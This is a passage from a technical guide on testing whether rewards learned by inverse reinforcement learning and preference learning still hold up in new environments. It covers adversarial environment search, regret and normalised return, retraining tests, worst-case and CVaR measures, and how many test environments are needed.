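The third way is to have a program search many environments for ones where the reward does badly. The designer doesn't need to suspect a particular flaw, but the program needs a way to recognise a bad result, which is difficult if the true reward is unknown. Two research groups got around this by keeping many candidate rewards and looking for environments where the choice between them matters.

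### How a search works

He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, wanted to speed up the way engineers write rewards by hand: choose one, discover a situation where it fails, revise it, and repeat. Their simulated car had to merge into the leftmost lane past other cars and traffic cones. The reward was a weighted sum of six features, among them speed, steering effort and closeness to other cars. The search goes as follows:

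1. A designer chooses weights that produce good driving in a first set of scenes.
2. The program treats these weights as evidence about the true ones. It assumes that the designer's choice leads to driving with a high true return in the scenes the designer looked at, and on that basis it gives each candidate set of weights a probability.
3. It draws a random batch of new scenes, with the cars and cones in other places, and estimates for each scene how far the designer's next answer would narrow down the candidates.
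4. It shows the designer the most informative scene. The designer revises the weights, and the program returns to step 2.

Although the program selects scenes for the information they provide rather than for failures, it tended to pick ones in which the current reward failed. In one of them, the car crashed even though there were only two other cars on the road.

He and Dragan compared this search with two simpler rules, picking scenes at random and picking the most crowded scenes, measured by the sum of inverse distances to the cars and cones. With a simulated designer and a known true reward, the search led to lower regret than either rule in a separate set of deployment scenes. The crowded scenes were often repetitive and no longer caused failures, probably because earlier revisions had already dealt with them.

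Fourteen robotics experts from the researchers' own institution then designed the rewards. Nobody knew the true reward, so the researchers counted violations of seven rules, such as no collisions and no leaving the road. The search again led to the fewest violations. In some of the scenes that the experts rated worst, the car broke none of the rules, and in several it narrowly missed another car. A search for rule violations would not have found those near misses. This is a good reason to search for disagreement between rewards, although the study was small and its rules are only a rough measure of good driving. The method also takes a lot of computation, since the program has to plan a drive for every candidate reward in every candidate scene.

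Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply a similar loop to demonstrations. Their program holds a probability P(R) for each candidate reward R. For each available environment T, it calculates how much return an agent must expect to lose because it doesn't know which candidate is right:

$$\min_{\pi}\sum_R P(R)\,\big[V^*(T,R)-V(T,R,\pi)\big]$$

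Here V* is the best return achievable in T under R, and V is the return of the policy π. The program picks the environment with the largest value, and an expert demonstrates the task there. The program then updates the probabilities and starts again.

Their example has two candidates, with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, and a discount factor of 0.9. In the first maze, one policy earns the maximum of 0.9⁶ under either candidate, so the expected loss is zero and a demonstration would be of little use. In the second, the best compromise earns the maximum under the likelier candidate and nothing under the other, for which a different route would have earned 0.9¹², or about 0.28. The expected loss is 0.3 × 0.28, about 0.085, and the program chooses the second maze. (The slides for the paper print 0.06, which does not follow from the formula.)

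In four simulated tasks, they compared rewards learned in searched environments, in random ones and in a single fixed one. The scores in separate test environments were:

| Task | Searched | Random | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 71 ± 2 | 53 ± 12 | 52 ± 7 |
| Hopper | 52 ± 4 | 56 ± 4 | 34 ± 4 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 ± 13 | 40 ± 11 | 16 ± 7 |
| Swimmer | 69 ± 12 | 53 ± 5 | 44 ± 8 |

Searching beat the fixed environment in all four tasks. It beat random environments in two tasks and did worse in the other two, where the differences were within the margins of error. Random sampling takes much less compute, so it is a baseline any search should have to beat.

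Villin and colleagues, two of whom also worked on that paper, later compared the same environment design search with their own rule, which picks the dynamics expected to reveal most about the reward. They collected 100 demonstrations from varied training dynamics and measured the largest shortfall in return under the 1,000 unseen dynamics. The shortfall was 0.126 with their rule, 0.165 with environment design, 0.196 when the learner took the training dynamics in turn, and 0.244 when it used only one.

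All these methods choose environments for training. A tester can instead run the loop until it picks an environment, then observe how the policy trained on the learned reward behaves there. In a simulation with a known true reward, the search can look directly for environments where the policy has high regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used such a search to choose training mazes for their simulated mice. It kept the mazes with the highest estimated regret and, in one version, made small random edits to them.

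Their experiments show two ways a search can miss failures. First, it can underestimate the best achievable return, which is needed to calculate regret. When the program calculated this return exactly, the version with edits worked in all three kinds of maze, even when revealing mazes were very rare. When it instead used the best return any policy had so far achieved in the maze, it failed on the keys and chests. Mice seldom got a high return there by chance, so the estimate was too low and bad behaviour appeared to cause little regret. Second, the search can miss failures if its edits cannot create a revealing maze, as happened when they never separated the cheese from the corner. Edits that could separate them prevented the failure even when the original generator produced no revealing mazes.

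### Controlling the degree of shift

Testing in a series of environments at increasing distances from training shows how far the environment can change before the learned reward fails, whereas a single held-out environment gives only a pass or a fail. Building such a series requires a measure of distance. For small environments with known dynamics, Villin and colleagues use the angle between the environments' *unidentifiable subspaces*. An environment's unidentifiable subspace contains every change to the reward that demonstrations in that environment cannot reveal.

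In the corridor with the coin in cell 5, the hidden change raises one weight and lowers the other by the same amount. With the coin in cell 1, it raises both equally. These changes point along (1, −1) and (1, 1), which are perpendicular, so an error hidden in one corridor shows up in the other. If the directions had been the same, both corridors would have hidden the same errors, and a reward learned in one would have worked in the other.

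Larger environments have many independent hidden changes, so comparing two of them takes a series of angles, called principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between any hidden change in one environment and any in the other. The second is the smallest among the directions at right angles to that first pair, and so on. When the reward is a full table of states and actions, the first angle is always zero, because adding a constant to every entry is a hidden change in every environment. Learning therefore depends on the second angle. If it is large enough, demonstrations in both environments together determine a reward that works under any dynamics. If the largest angle is small, a reward learned in one environment will transfer to the other.

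Villin and colleagues built four types of training set, each with ten dynamics. They used an evolutionary search that repeatedly altered candidate sets and kept those closest to a target. The table shows the targets and the average angles the sets reached, converted from radians.

| Type of set | Target | Second angle | Largest angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | largest angle 0° | 0° | 0° |
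| Similar | second angle 0° | 0° | 56° |
| Uniformly diverse | second angle 45° for every pair | 2° | 66° |
| Arbitrarily diverse | second angle 60°, uneven between pairs | 33° | 83° |

The "uniformly diverse" sets fell far short of their target and, measured by the second angle, hardly differ from the "similar" ones. A test report should therefore give the actual degree of shift in the environments rather than the intended one. Larger angles within the training set did not guarantee better transfer. With the researchers' own selection rule, the largest shortfall under unseen dynamics was 0.029 after training on the uniformly diverse sets and 0.126 after training on the arbitrarily diverse ones.

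A tester can calculate the angles between the training environment and each candidate test environment without knowing the true reward, then choose test environments with small, medium and large angles. This calculation is impossible for a robot with cameras in a real kitchen, so the tester has to use cruder measures, such as floor friction or the number of unfamiliar objects.

The direction of the shift also affects whether a learned reward transfers. Larian and colleagues describe two small gridworlds with the same true reward. Every reward that fits all the optimal demonstrations in the first also fits those in the second, but some rewards that fit the second do not fit the first. A reward learned in the first grid therefore transfers to the second, while one learned in the second may fail in the first.

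### Two held-out tests from 2026

Larian and colleagues tested whether a teacher who chooses environments carefully can produce a reward that works in other environments. They used two families of 50 layouts each. The first consisted of six-by-six grids. In the second, an agent had to reach a goal without stepping into lava. The true reward in this second family gave lava a weight of −8, standing next to lava −2, and each step −0.05. They held out 10 layouts from each family and repeated the experiment ten times, with new layouts and a new split each time.

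The HSCOT method first lists every constraint on the reward that feedback in each training layout could provide. It then repeatedly picks the layout that adds the most new constraints until it has covered the list, and chooses individual pieces of feedback in the same way. The baseline spread the same number of questions evenly at random across the layouts. With HSCOT, average regret was zero on the held-out grids for all four types of feedback and close to zero on the lava layouts. With the baseline, regret was clearly above zero in both families. HSCOT also needed few layouts, using 4.3 grids on average with demonstrations, compared with 5.2 for the baseline.

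This is good evidence that the choice of training environments matters, but weaker evidence of robustness to a shift, because the held-out layouts came from the same generator as the training ones. Larian and colleagues state their assumption that low regret in training is a proxy for low regret elsewhere if both sets of environments come from the same distribution. The teacher in their experiments also knew the true reward. A harder test would have kept the reward and changed the type of layout, for example by training on layouts with little lava and testing on narrow paths through it.

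Amin and colleagues changed the objects in the held-out environments. In their method, GIFT, a language model compares a person's demonstrations with ordinary robot movements and describes what the person seems to want, such as packing art supplies. When new objects appear, the model matches each one to a training object with the same role or marks it as irrelevant. The learned reward stays fixed, so if the model matches clay to a paintbrush from training, the reward scores the clay as though it were the paintbrush.

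The researchers tested GIFT on four tasks with a simulated robot arm: placing a mug, sweeping things away from a spill, packing a backpack and filling a drawer. According to the abstract, they used over 50 unseen objects, but the description of the experiment gives over 50 in total, split into training and test objects for each task. They also varied the start, the goal and the positions of the objects. For each scene, they measured whether the learned reward was higher for the trajectory a person would prefer in each of 250 pairs. GIFT improved on the next best method by 20% in the backpack and drawer tasks and by 7% in the other two. The next best methods matched objects by appearance, by name, or with a language model that had no statement of the person's intent.

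Because so many factors changed together, these totals alone cannot show why the other methods did worse. Amin and colleagues therefore added hand-built cases for the two harder tasks. A toothbrush has a name similar to "paintbrush", a broomstick looks like a paintbrush, and a metal paintbrush could belong with either art supplies or metal tools. The methods based on names or looks needed a similarity threshold, and in one version the researchers chose the threshold that scored best on the test set. This is the leak described above, but here it favoured the competing methods, and the researchers labelled those results an upper bound. Those methods still made many errors, because a threshold that excluded one kind of misleading object let in another.

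The program received the names of the objects as text, so the test did not measure whether it could recognise them through a camera. The 250 pairs measure whether the reward ranks given trajectories correctly, which does not establish how a policy trained on that reward would behave.

### Impossible, trivial and unrealistic environments

About a third of the mazes in the experiments by Villin and colleagues were unsolvable. These mazes helped the learner, but in a test they would distort the score. They make every reward look worse than it is when the measure is return, and better when the measure is regret, because no policy can fall short of a best possible return of zero. For example, if a third of the mazes are unsolvable, a reward that fails in half of the solvable ones would appear by regret to fail in only a third of all mazes. The remedy is to find the best achievable return in each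 environment first, by calculation or by training a policy on the true reward, and to report the impossible environments separately. A search for test environments should likewise look for high regret rather than low return, or it may fill the test set with unsolvable mazes.

The opposite error is to choose an environment in which even a bad reward leads to success. If the cheese is moved out of the corner but still lies on the only path there, a mouse heading for the corner will find it anyway. One can check for this by training a policy on a reward known to be wrong, such as one for reaching the corner. If that policy also passes, the environment cannot distinguish the wrong reward from the right one. Another check is to test a policy that copies the expert's actions. In the Swimmer task of Kleine Buening and colleagues, one such policy scored 124 in the demonstration environments and 130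 in the test environments, well above the policies trained on learned rewards. The shift was evidently too mild to reduce the copied policy's score, so the task provides little evidence about the advantage of learning a reward.

A search can also produce scenes that would never occur in use. For example, a program that can place cars anywhere may put one where no driver could have reached. He and Dragan name the lack of realistic distributions of environments as an open problem for their method. One safeguard is to let the search vary only the factors on the original list, within the ranges given there, and then have someone who knows the setting where the system will be used review the worst cases. This person should judge whether each scene is possible before seeing how the reward performed in it.

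Realistic test environments should still include rare cases. A failure that lowers return by 1,000 and happens once in 100,000 trips reduces the average as much as one that lowers it by 1 and happens once in 100. If the rare failure injures someone, the average is the wrong comparison. A search for failures does not show how often the scenes it finds occur, so its results should not be averaged with those from a random sample. It is better to report performance in environments sampled to resemble actual use separately from the worst failures found by searching or by hand, with an estimate of how likely each situation is. After a repair, both sets of tests need to be rerun in new environments, because a change that prevents a rare crash can make ordinary driving worse.

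## Average return of a policy trained on the learned reward

The most direct test of a learned reward is to train policies on it in the held-out environments and measure how much true reward they earn. In a simulation with a known true reward, the procedure is:

1. Freeze the learned reward, so that nothing that happens during the test can change it.
2. In one held-out environment, train a new policy from scratch, with the learned reward as its only reward signal.
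3. Switch off training, run the policy many times in that environment, score each run with the true reward and take the mean.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with other random seeds, which set the policy's initial weights and its early exploration.
5. Do the same in every other held-out environment. Average over the seeds within each environment first, then over the environments.

These steps test one learned reward. Testing the method that produced it also requires repeating the reward learning several times, because two runs on equally good data can produce rewards with different faults. Retraining in the environment the data came from is also useful. If the policy does badly there too, the change of environment is not the cause.

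### Normalised return and regret

A true return of 2,000 is hard to interpret on its own, so testers run other policies in the same environments for comparison. A policy trained on the true reward, with the same algorithm and number of steps, shows what return the agent would have got if the learned reward were perfect. A random policy shows what return an agent gets without learning. A policy trained to copy the demonstrator's actions directly shows whether inferring a reward led to a higher return than imitation.

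The random policy and the best policy mark the ends of a scale. Let V(π) be the expected true return of a policy π in the test environment, $\hat\pi$ the policy trained on the learned reward, and π* the best possible policy. Then

$$\text{normalised return}=\frac{V(\hat\pi)-V(\pi_{\text{random}})}{V(\pi^*)-V(\pi_{\text{random}})}$$

$$\text{normalised regret}=\frac{V(\pi^*)-V(\hat\pi)}{V(\pi^*)-V(\pi_{\text{random}})}$$

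Normalised return and normalised regret always add up to 1. A normalised return of 1 means the policy does as well as the best possible policy, 0 means it does as well as a random policy, and a negative value means it does worse than random. In large environments nobody knows the best possible policy, so testers use a policy trained on the true reward instead. That policy may not be the best, so the score can exceed 1.

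Suppose a mouse has 50 steps to find the cheese and earns 1 if it succeeds, with no discounting. Its expected return is then the share of runs in which it finds the cheese.

| Maze | Random policy | Policy trained on learned reward | Best policy | Normalised return | Normalised regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.10 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Winding | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
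| Tiny | 0.98 | 0.95 | 1.00 | −1.50 | 2.50 |

The average normalised return is −0.07, slightly worse than random, yet the mouse finds the cheese in 79% of runs overall, compared with 43% for the random policy. The discrepancy comes from the tiny maze, where the gap between random and best is only 0.02, so dividing by it turns a trivial loss into a huge one. The division also magnifies noise. If the tester estimates the 0.95 from 100 runs, chance will typically shift it by about 0.02, and the normalised return by a full point. If the random policy always succeeded too, the gap would be zero and the score undefined.

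One remedy is to set a minimum gap before looking at the results and report any environment below it separately, with its raw returns. Another is to add up the gains across environments before dividing. Across the three mazes, the policy gains 1.09 over random out of a possible 1.72, for a score of 0.63. This works because all the mazes use the same scale from 0 to 1. If returns were in the thousands in one environment and fractions in another, the first would dominate the score.

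Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, divide the regret by the best achievable return and don't use the random policy as a baseline. This can make a bad policy look good. In their smallest environment, the agent's only real choice is between three actions at the start. With a discount factor of 0.5, the best action is worth 10.42 and the worst 9.00, so a reward that led the agent to the worst action would have an error of 0.14. Choosing at random is worth 9.76, so the normalised return for the worst action is about −1.15.

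Even on this lenient scale, some rewards that explained the demonstrations perfectly did badly. The learner in this environment observed two experts with the same reward but different discount factors, and was not given these factors. For every pair of discount factors the researchers tried, some reward explained both experts. They tested these rewards under 100 random combinations of dynamics and discount factor, and about 40% of the rewards had an average error above 0.5.

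### Why the sampler policy's score is no substitute

In preference learning, a policy trains alongside the reward and supplies the clips that people compare. The true return of this sampler policy is available without any retraining, but it does not show how well a new policy would do if trained only on the final reward. The sampler trained on a long series of rewards, which new comparisons kept correcting for the kind of behaviour it was producing at the time. By the end, the sampler already behaves well, and the final reward only needs to maintain that behaviour. A retrained policy starts out behaving randomly and has only the final reward to learn from.

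In 2023 McKinney and colleagues measured the difference on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot whose true reward is its forward speed minus a penalty for effort. They kept the number of comparisons at 2,000 and varied how long the sampler trained between rounds of comparisons, from 1 million to 8 million steps in total. For each training length, they ran reward learning ten times and trained five new policies on each frozen reward, which gave 50 retrained policies.

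A larger budget raised the sampler's true return but lowered that of the retrained policies. The budget of 8 million steps was therefore the wrong choice for reusing the reward, although it gave the sampler its highest score.

The researchers suspect that the clips caused this. With 1 million steps, the comparisons covered everything from poor to good running, while with 8 million, most of them came from good running. The reward network may then have had too little data on how to get from bad running to good, which a new policy has to learn first. In a 10-by-10 grid, however, more sampler training did not noticeably harm the retrained policies, even though the learned reward drifted away from the true one after 400,000 steps.

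In a second experiment, McKinney and colleagues compared a single reward network with an ensemble of five in the two-room environment, where the true reward is for staying in the inner room. Each of the five networks trained on its own random resample of the comparisons, and the learned reward was the mean of their rescaled outputs. The samplers did about equally well either way. Policies retrained on a single network varied enormously in performance, as reported above, but every policy retrained on the ensemble did at least as well as its sampler.

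The ensemble helps because different networks tend to make different errors about the outer room. Suppose one network gives a cell there a score of 15 and the other four give it 0. The mean is 3, which is too low to draw the policy out of the inner room if cells there score 10. Averaging would not remove an error that all five networks shared.

Both experiments retrained policies in the environment that supplied the data, so the distribution shift caused by optimisation was enough on its own to produce the failures. However, the environments were simple, and McKinney and colleagues caution that ensembles and shorter sampler training may not help in larger systems. Ibarz and colleagues had already run a similar test on Atari games in 2018, but gave it only half a page of their paper.

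The sampler's score is the right measure for someone who only wants to use the sampler in the environment where it trained. McKinney and colleagues argue that this person has learned a policy rather than a reward.

### Transferring the reward or transferring the policy

When the environment changes, a developer can run the old policy unchanged or train a new policy on the learned reward. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) gives examples in which a copied policy behaves meaninglessly in a new environment, in one case even when it starts from the same state as the expert.

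*OPIRL* (Hoshino, Ota and colleagues, 2021) infers a reward *off-policy*, meaning that it reuses stored experience from earlier in training and so needs fewer new interactions with the environment. The researchers compared the two kinds of transfer directly by learning rewards and policies in one environment and moving them to a changed one. In a maze, they shifted a barrier from the left to the right. They also changed the body of a four-legged robot, either doubling the length of its legs or shortening the front two. The table gives the average true returns over five seeds.

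| Method | What it transfers | Maze | Long legs | Short front legs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAC | policy | −32.1 | −4.1 | −39.4 |
| OPOLO | policy | −36.0 | −23.5 | −47.2 |
| AIRL | reward | −44.4 | −42.8 | −9.1 |
| f-IRL | reward | −120.0 | 554.4 | 463.1 |
| OPIRL | reward | −14.4 | 2,024.1 | 621.9 |
| Training on the true reward | – | −8.4 | 5,419.4 | 729.9 |

The transferred policies walked well in the original body but failed to move forward in either new one. Policies retrained on OPIRL's reward earned 85% as much return as policies trained on the true reward when the front legs were short, but only 37% as much when all the legs were long. The paper calls both results near-optimal, which is hard to defend for the long-legged body. The standard deviation for that body was 1,434.5, so some of the retrained policies probably did far worse than the average.

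The table has no row for a random policy, which is needed to calculate a normalised return. Dividing by the true-reward policy's return doesn't work in the maze, where returns are negative. A return of −14.4 is worse than the true-reward policy's −8.4, but the ratio is 1.7, which would suggest it is better. Averaging the raw returns would also mislead, because it would put f-IRL, with a mean of 299, far above DAC, with −25, although f-IRL did much worse than any other method in the maze.

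AIRL's low scores with the changed bodies are weak evidence about transfer. In a separate experiment by Hoshino and colleagues, with a single demonstration and an unchanged four-legged robot, AIRL's own policy earned −44, while the expert earned 4,875. A method that fails without a shift will usually fail with one, so the retraining test should include the original environment.

In *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024) tried to make the learned reward less dependent on quirks of the data. A reward fitted to pooled demonstrations from several experts may pick up the habits of whichever expert contributed most. For each expert separately, their method penalises the reward to the extent that multiplying it by a slightly different constant would improve the fit. The aim is a reward that fits every expert equally well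 without adjustment, so that it reflects the task they share.

Rewards were learned from ten demonstrations per robot. The physical parameters of the simulation were then changed at random, and new policies were trained from scratch for 1 million steps. The table shows true returns after a change in body mass, for rewards learned with AIRL. The smoothness penalty, a more common technique, stops the reward from changing sharply between similar inputs.

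| Robot | No penalty | Smoothness penalty | Invariance penalty | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 581 | 1,194 | 1,880 | 3,168 |
| Walker2d | −3 | 3,388 | 4,163 | 3,565 |
| Hopper | 78 | 3,383 | 3,335 | 3,120 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,046 | 4,389 | 4,478 | 4,341 |
| Humanoid | 4,452 | 1,789 | 5,108 | 4,774 |

The invariance penalty gave higher returns than no penalty on all five robots. Its advantage over the smoothness penalty is clear only for the humanoid, since the other differences are small compared with the spread between runs. The researchers also chose the penalty strength that gave the best results for each robot, so the scores are somewhat optimistic. On four robots the retrained policy earned more than the expert, so the expert's return is not the best achievable. Normalising by it would give the walker a score of 1.17.

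Two papers from 2026 report transfer results on a normalised scale. Gui, Doshi and Banerjee (2026), in *ConTraIRL*, combine dynamics and goals that each appeared in the demonstrations but never together, such as a familiar friction setting with a familiar target speed. Across four simulated robots, their policies earned between 93% and 97% of the expert's return in the new combinations. The best-known weakness of such figures is that the test environment can leak into training, and here it did so by design. The method received 20% of the states from an expert's trajectory in the target environment, and it kept updating the reward while the policy trained there. On HalfCheetah, the score depended heavily on these extra data:

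| Share of the target expert's states | 20% | 10% | 5% | 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return relative to the expert | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.04 |

Only the last column covers an environment with no demonstrations, and the policy there earned almost no return. Gui and colleagues say that transfer without target data is outside the scope of their work. Their result is useful to someone who can collect a few expert states in each new environment, but it does not show that a frozen reward would transfer.

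Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measured how return falls as the shift grows. They simulated a recommender system whose users tire of topics they see too often, and inferred a separate reward for each user. They then recommended each user's favourite genre less and less, which pushed users into situations that were rare in the training data. A policy that copied each user's past choices did well when the genre was not suppressed, but got worse as suppression increased.

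For two of the competing methods that infer rewards, normalised return fell by about 17 percentage points for every additional 10% of time a user spent in unfamiliar states. The researchers' own method showed no clear fall, with an estimated rise of 2.6 points (95% confidence interval −3.2 to 8.3). Their method assumes that all users' choices are mixtures of a few shared patterns, so data from one user can fill the gaps in another's. The experiment does not show how well the method would work for users who don't fit that assumption.

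### Choices that change the score

The result depends on how long the policy trains. If training is too short, the policy will earn a low true return even when the learned reward is good. Longer training gives the policy more time to find states that the learned reward scores too highly, so the true return may rise at first and then fall. A tester can choose the number of steps in advance, based on how long a policy needs to learn from the true reward, and plot the true return throughout training. Reporting the highest point on that curve would be misleading, because finding it requires the true reward, which a developer will not have in real use.

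In 2022 Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, cited by McKinney and colleagues, found that larger policy networks sometimes scored higher on a flawed hand-written reward but lower on the true one. A learned reward that passes the test with a small network may therefore fail with a larger one, so the test should use an algorithm at least as capable as the one planned for deployment.

The scale of the learned reward can also affect the average return of the trained policy. Many algorithms keep the policy somewhat random, and the amount of randomness depends on the size of the rewards. In their grid experiments, McKinney and colleagues used policies that choose each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/0.1), where Q is the action's long-run value. When there are only two actions and their values differ by 0.1, such a policy picks the better one 73% of the time. Multiplying the reward by 10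 makes the policy pick the better action almost every time, although the reward still ranks all trajectories the same way. Testers should therefore put all the rewards they compare on the same scale before retraining.

The 50 retrained policies per budget in the HalfCheetah experiment came from only ten learned rewards, so they are not 50 independent samples. If most of the variation is between rewards rather than between retrainings, the 50 results carry little more information than one result per reward would. Treating them as independent could then make the error bars too narrow by a factor of up to √5, or about 2.2. When computing time is limited, learning more rewards is usually better than retraining more often on each one.

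In a small environment with known dynamics, a program can calculate the best policy for the learned reward instead of training one. Yao and colleagues did this in their tests. Tran and colleagues tested transferred policies only in the recommender system, partly because their driving and navigation tasks would have required a neural network to approximate the best policy. The results would then have reflected the network's errors as well as the learned reward's.

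An exact calculation shows what behaviour the reward favours, but not whether an ordinary algorithm could learn that behaviour. It can be harsher than training, because it finds any loophole in the reward, however hard it would be to reach by trial and error. It can also be kinder, because it succeeds with rewards that are correct but too sparse to learn from. The better choice depends on how the developer intends to use the reward. (Telling a bad reward apart from a failed training run takes further checks, which a later section describes.)

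### What an average hides

Suppose a policy trained on one learned reward gets a normalised return of 0.8 in each of ten environments, and a policy trained on another gets 1 in eight of them and 0 in the other two. Both average 0.8, but if the two environments where the second policy fails are the ones with people nearby, the first reward is clearly better. Minimum and tail measures, covered in the next section, can distinguish them.

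The average also depends on which environments the tester included. Adding ten more easy mazes would raise the second reward's score to 0.9. The average estimates performance in deployment only if each type of environment is roughly as common in the test as in deployment.

Averaging over seeds can hide just as much. In the two-room experiment with single reward networks, the returns of the retrained policies varied so much that the mean would be close to few of them. A developer who trains and deploys a single policy gets one of these returns rather than their average. Plotting each retrained policy as a separate point shows this spread.

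The true return includes partial credit, so a policy can earn much of it without completing the task. Gui and colleagues also tested simulated robots that help a person eat, drink or scratch an itch. One imitation method earned 61% of the expert's return but completed the task in only 31% of runs. ConTraIRL earned 70% of the expert's return, nine percentage points more, but completed the task in 62% of runs, twice as many.

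## Worst-case return across held-out environments

Suppose a company tests two learned rewards for a delivery robot in ten held-out environments. Policies trained on reward A earn a true return of 0.95 in nine of them and −0.5 in the tenth, where the robot drives into a glass door. Policies trained on reward B earn 0.75 in all ten.

| Measure | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean return | 0.805 | 0.75 |
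| Lowest return | −0.5 | 0.75 |
| Mean of the worst fifth | 0.225 | 0.75 |

The worst fifth consists of two environments, so reward A's score on that measure is the average of −0.5 and 0.95. Reward A has the higher mean, but reward B does much better on both worst-case measures.

The right choice depends partly on how common such doors are. If a share p of all environments has one, A's mean return is 0.95 − 1.45p, which is higher than B's whenever p is below about 14%. At 1%, A's mean is 0.94, so a company that makes many deliveries should prefer A if the return penalizes a broken door by the right amount. The case for B is stronger if nobody knows p, or if the company would not accept the accident for any gain in mean return, as with hitting a child.

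### Four measures

Let $\hat\pi_e$ be the policy trained on the learned reward in environment e, and $\pi^*_e$ the best possible policy there. With V standing for expected true return, as before,

$$\text{worst-case return}=\min_e V_e(\hat\pi_e)$$

$$\text{maximum regret}=\max_e\,\big[V_e(\pi^*_e)-V_e(\hat\pi_e)\big]$$

The table does not contain the best achievable returns needed to calculate maximum regret, but comparing the two policies gives a lower bound on the regret of each. Reward B's policy earns 0.75 in the tenth environment, so A's regret there is at least 1.25. Reward A's policy earns 0.95 in the other environments, so B's regret there is at least 0.20.

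*Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the mean over a chosen fraction of cases, starting from the worst. It equals the ordinary mean when the fraction is 100% and the minimum when the fraction is very small. In the example, reward B has the higher CVaR when the fraction covers at most seven of the ten environments.

Papers use opposite conventions for the CVaR level. In *Return Capping* (2025), CVaR at level 0.1 is the mean of the worst 10%. In *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling* (2026), the mean over the hardest 10% of tasks is CVaR at level 0.9. Writing "mean of the worst 10%" is safer.

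The two papers also average over different things, trajectories in one and tasks in the other. Suppose that in one environment a policy earns a return of 1 in 19 out of 20 runs and −5 in the other run. Its expected return there is 0.7, and a CVaR over environments uses only this average. A CVaR over the worst 5% of trajectories would be −5.

The last measure, the rate of visits to unsafe states, is the share of runs in which the agent enters a state that the tester marked as unsafe in advance. It catches rare accidents that barely change the return. *Beyond Expected Values* (2026), a paper on planning under risk, reports the rate of events such as bankruptcies and falls from a cliff alongside the mean of the lowest returns. Testers should report the rate for the worst environment as well as overall, because 1% overall can mean 10% in one environment and none in nine others.

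A count of unsafe events can miss dangerous behavior or include justified behavior, depending on how the events are defined. The seven driving rules that He and Dragan used did not cover tailgating, so a car could follow others dangerously closely and get a perfect score. They also point out that slamming on the brakes, which breaks a rule, is justified when there has been an accident ahead.

### Hard environments and bad rewards

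The lowest return may say more about the environment than about the learned reward. Take two mazes:

| Maze | Best achievable return | Policy trained on learned reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huge | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Small | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

The lowest return is 0.09, in the huge maze, where the policy does almost as well as any policy could. The learned reward's fault appears in the small maze instead. Fixing that fault completely would leave the lowest return at 0.09 but reduce the maximum regret from 0.55 to 0.01.

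*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques et al., 2020) traces these measures back to rules for decisions under ignorance, where the probabilities are unknown. Averaging over all environments with equal weight follows Laplace's principle of insufficient reason. Abraham Wald proposed choosing the option with the best worst-case outcome, and Leonard Savage the one with the smallest maximum regret.

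They also prove that Savage's rule picks a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible, provided that such a policy exists and every outcome is clearly a success or a failure. That is, the gap between the worst success and the best failure must be larger than the differences among successes or among failures. A policy that fails in a solvable environment has a regret at least as large as this gap, while a policy that succeeds wherever possible always has a smaller regret. Maximizing the minimum return offers no such guarantee, because one unsolvable environment can give every policy the same minimum.

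Abdel Sadek and colleagues changed the search for their mouse's training mazes to look for low return instead of high regret. About 18% of the mazes with the cheese in the corner were unsolvable to begin with, because walls happened to block the way. Among the mazes the search collected, the share was around 80% for most mixtures of training mazes. Mice trained on this collection did badly even in ordinary mazes.

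Regret is harder to measure than return because it requires knowing the best policy's return. Dennis and colleagues trained a second agent in each environment and estimated regret as the difference between the two agents' returns. In a test of a learned reward, the policy trained on the true reward can serve as the second agent.

Approximations of regret designed for training can be misleading in tests. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, found that common approximations tracked the agent's success rate rather than its regret, so they often selected environments the agent had already mastered. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) gives a score of zero to any environment that no run has ever solved, on the assumption that it is unsolvable. This saves time in training, but in a test it could hide the worst failures,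 which occur in solvable environments where the reference policy failed too.

### How many environments a test needs

If one environment in ten contains a glass door, a random set of ten has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of containing none. Reward A would then have scored 0.95 in every environment and looked better than B on every measure.

In general, if a share ε of environments causes failure, n independent random environments include at least one of them with probability

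$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

If ε = 1% of environments cause failure, a tester who samples n = 100 environments has a 63% chance of seeing at least one failure. Raising that chance to 95% takes 299 environments. If none of the 299 produces a failure, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that less than 1% of environments cause failure. More generally, a tester who sees n successes and no failures can rule out failure rates above about 3/n at the same confidence level.

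Raising the confidence level requires far fewer additional environments than ruling out rarer failures. Going from 95% to 99.9% confidence raises the number needed from 299 to 688. Going from a 1% to a 0.1% failure rate at 95% confidence raises it from 299 to 2,995. The same pattern holds in the *scenario approach*, which uses random samples of the conditions a system may face to give guarantees about it. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) explains that the number of samples grows in proportion to one over the tolerated share of violations, but only with the logarithm of the confidence parameter.

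The calculation also applies to the lowest observed return. With 299 environments, a tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of environments would give a lower return. The calculation doesn't limit how much lower those returns could be, so the next environment could give −0.5 or −500.

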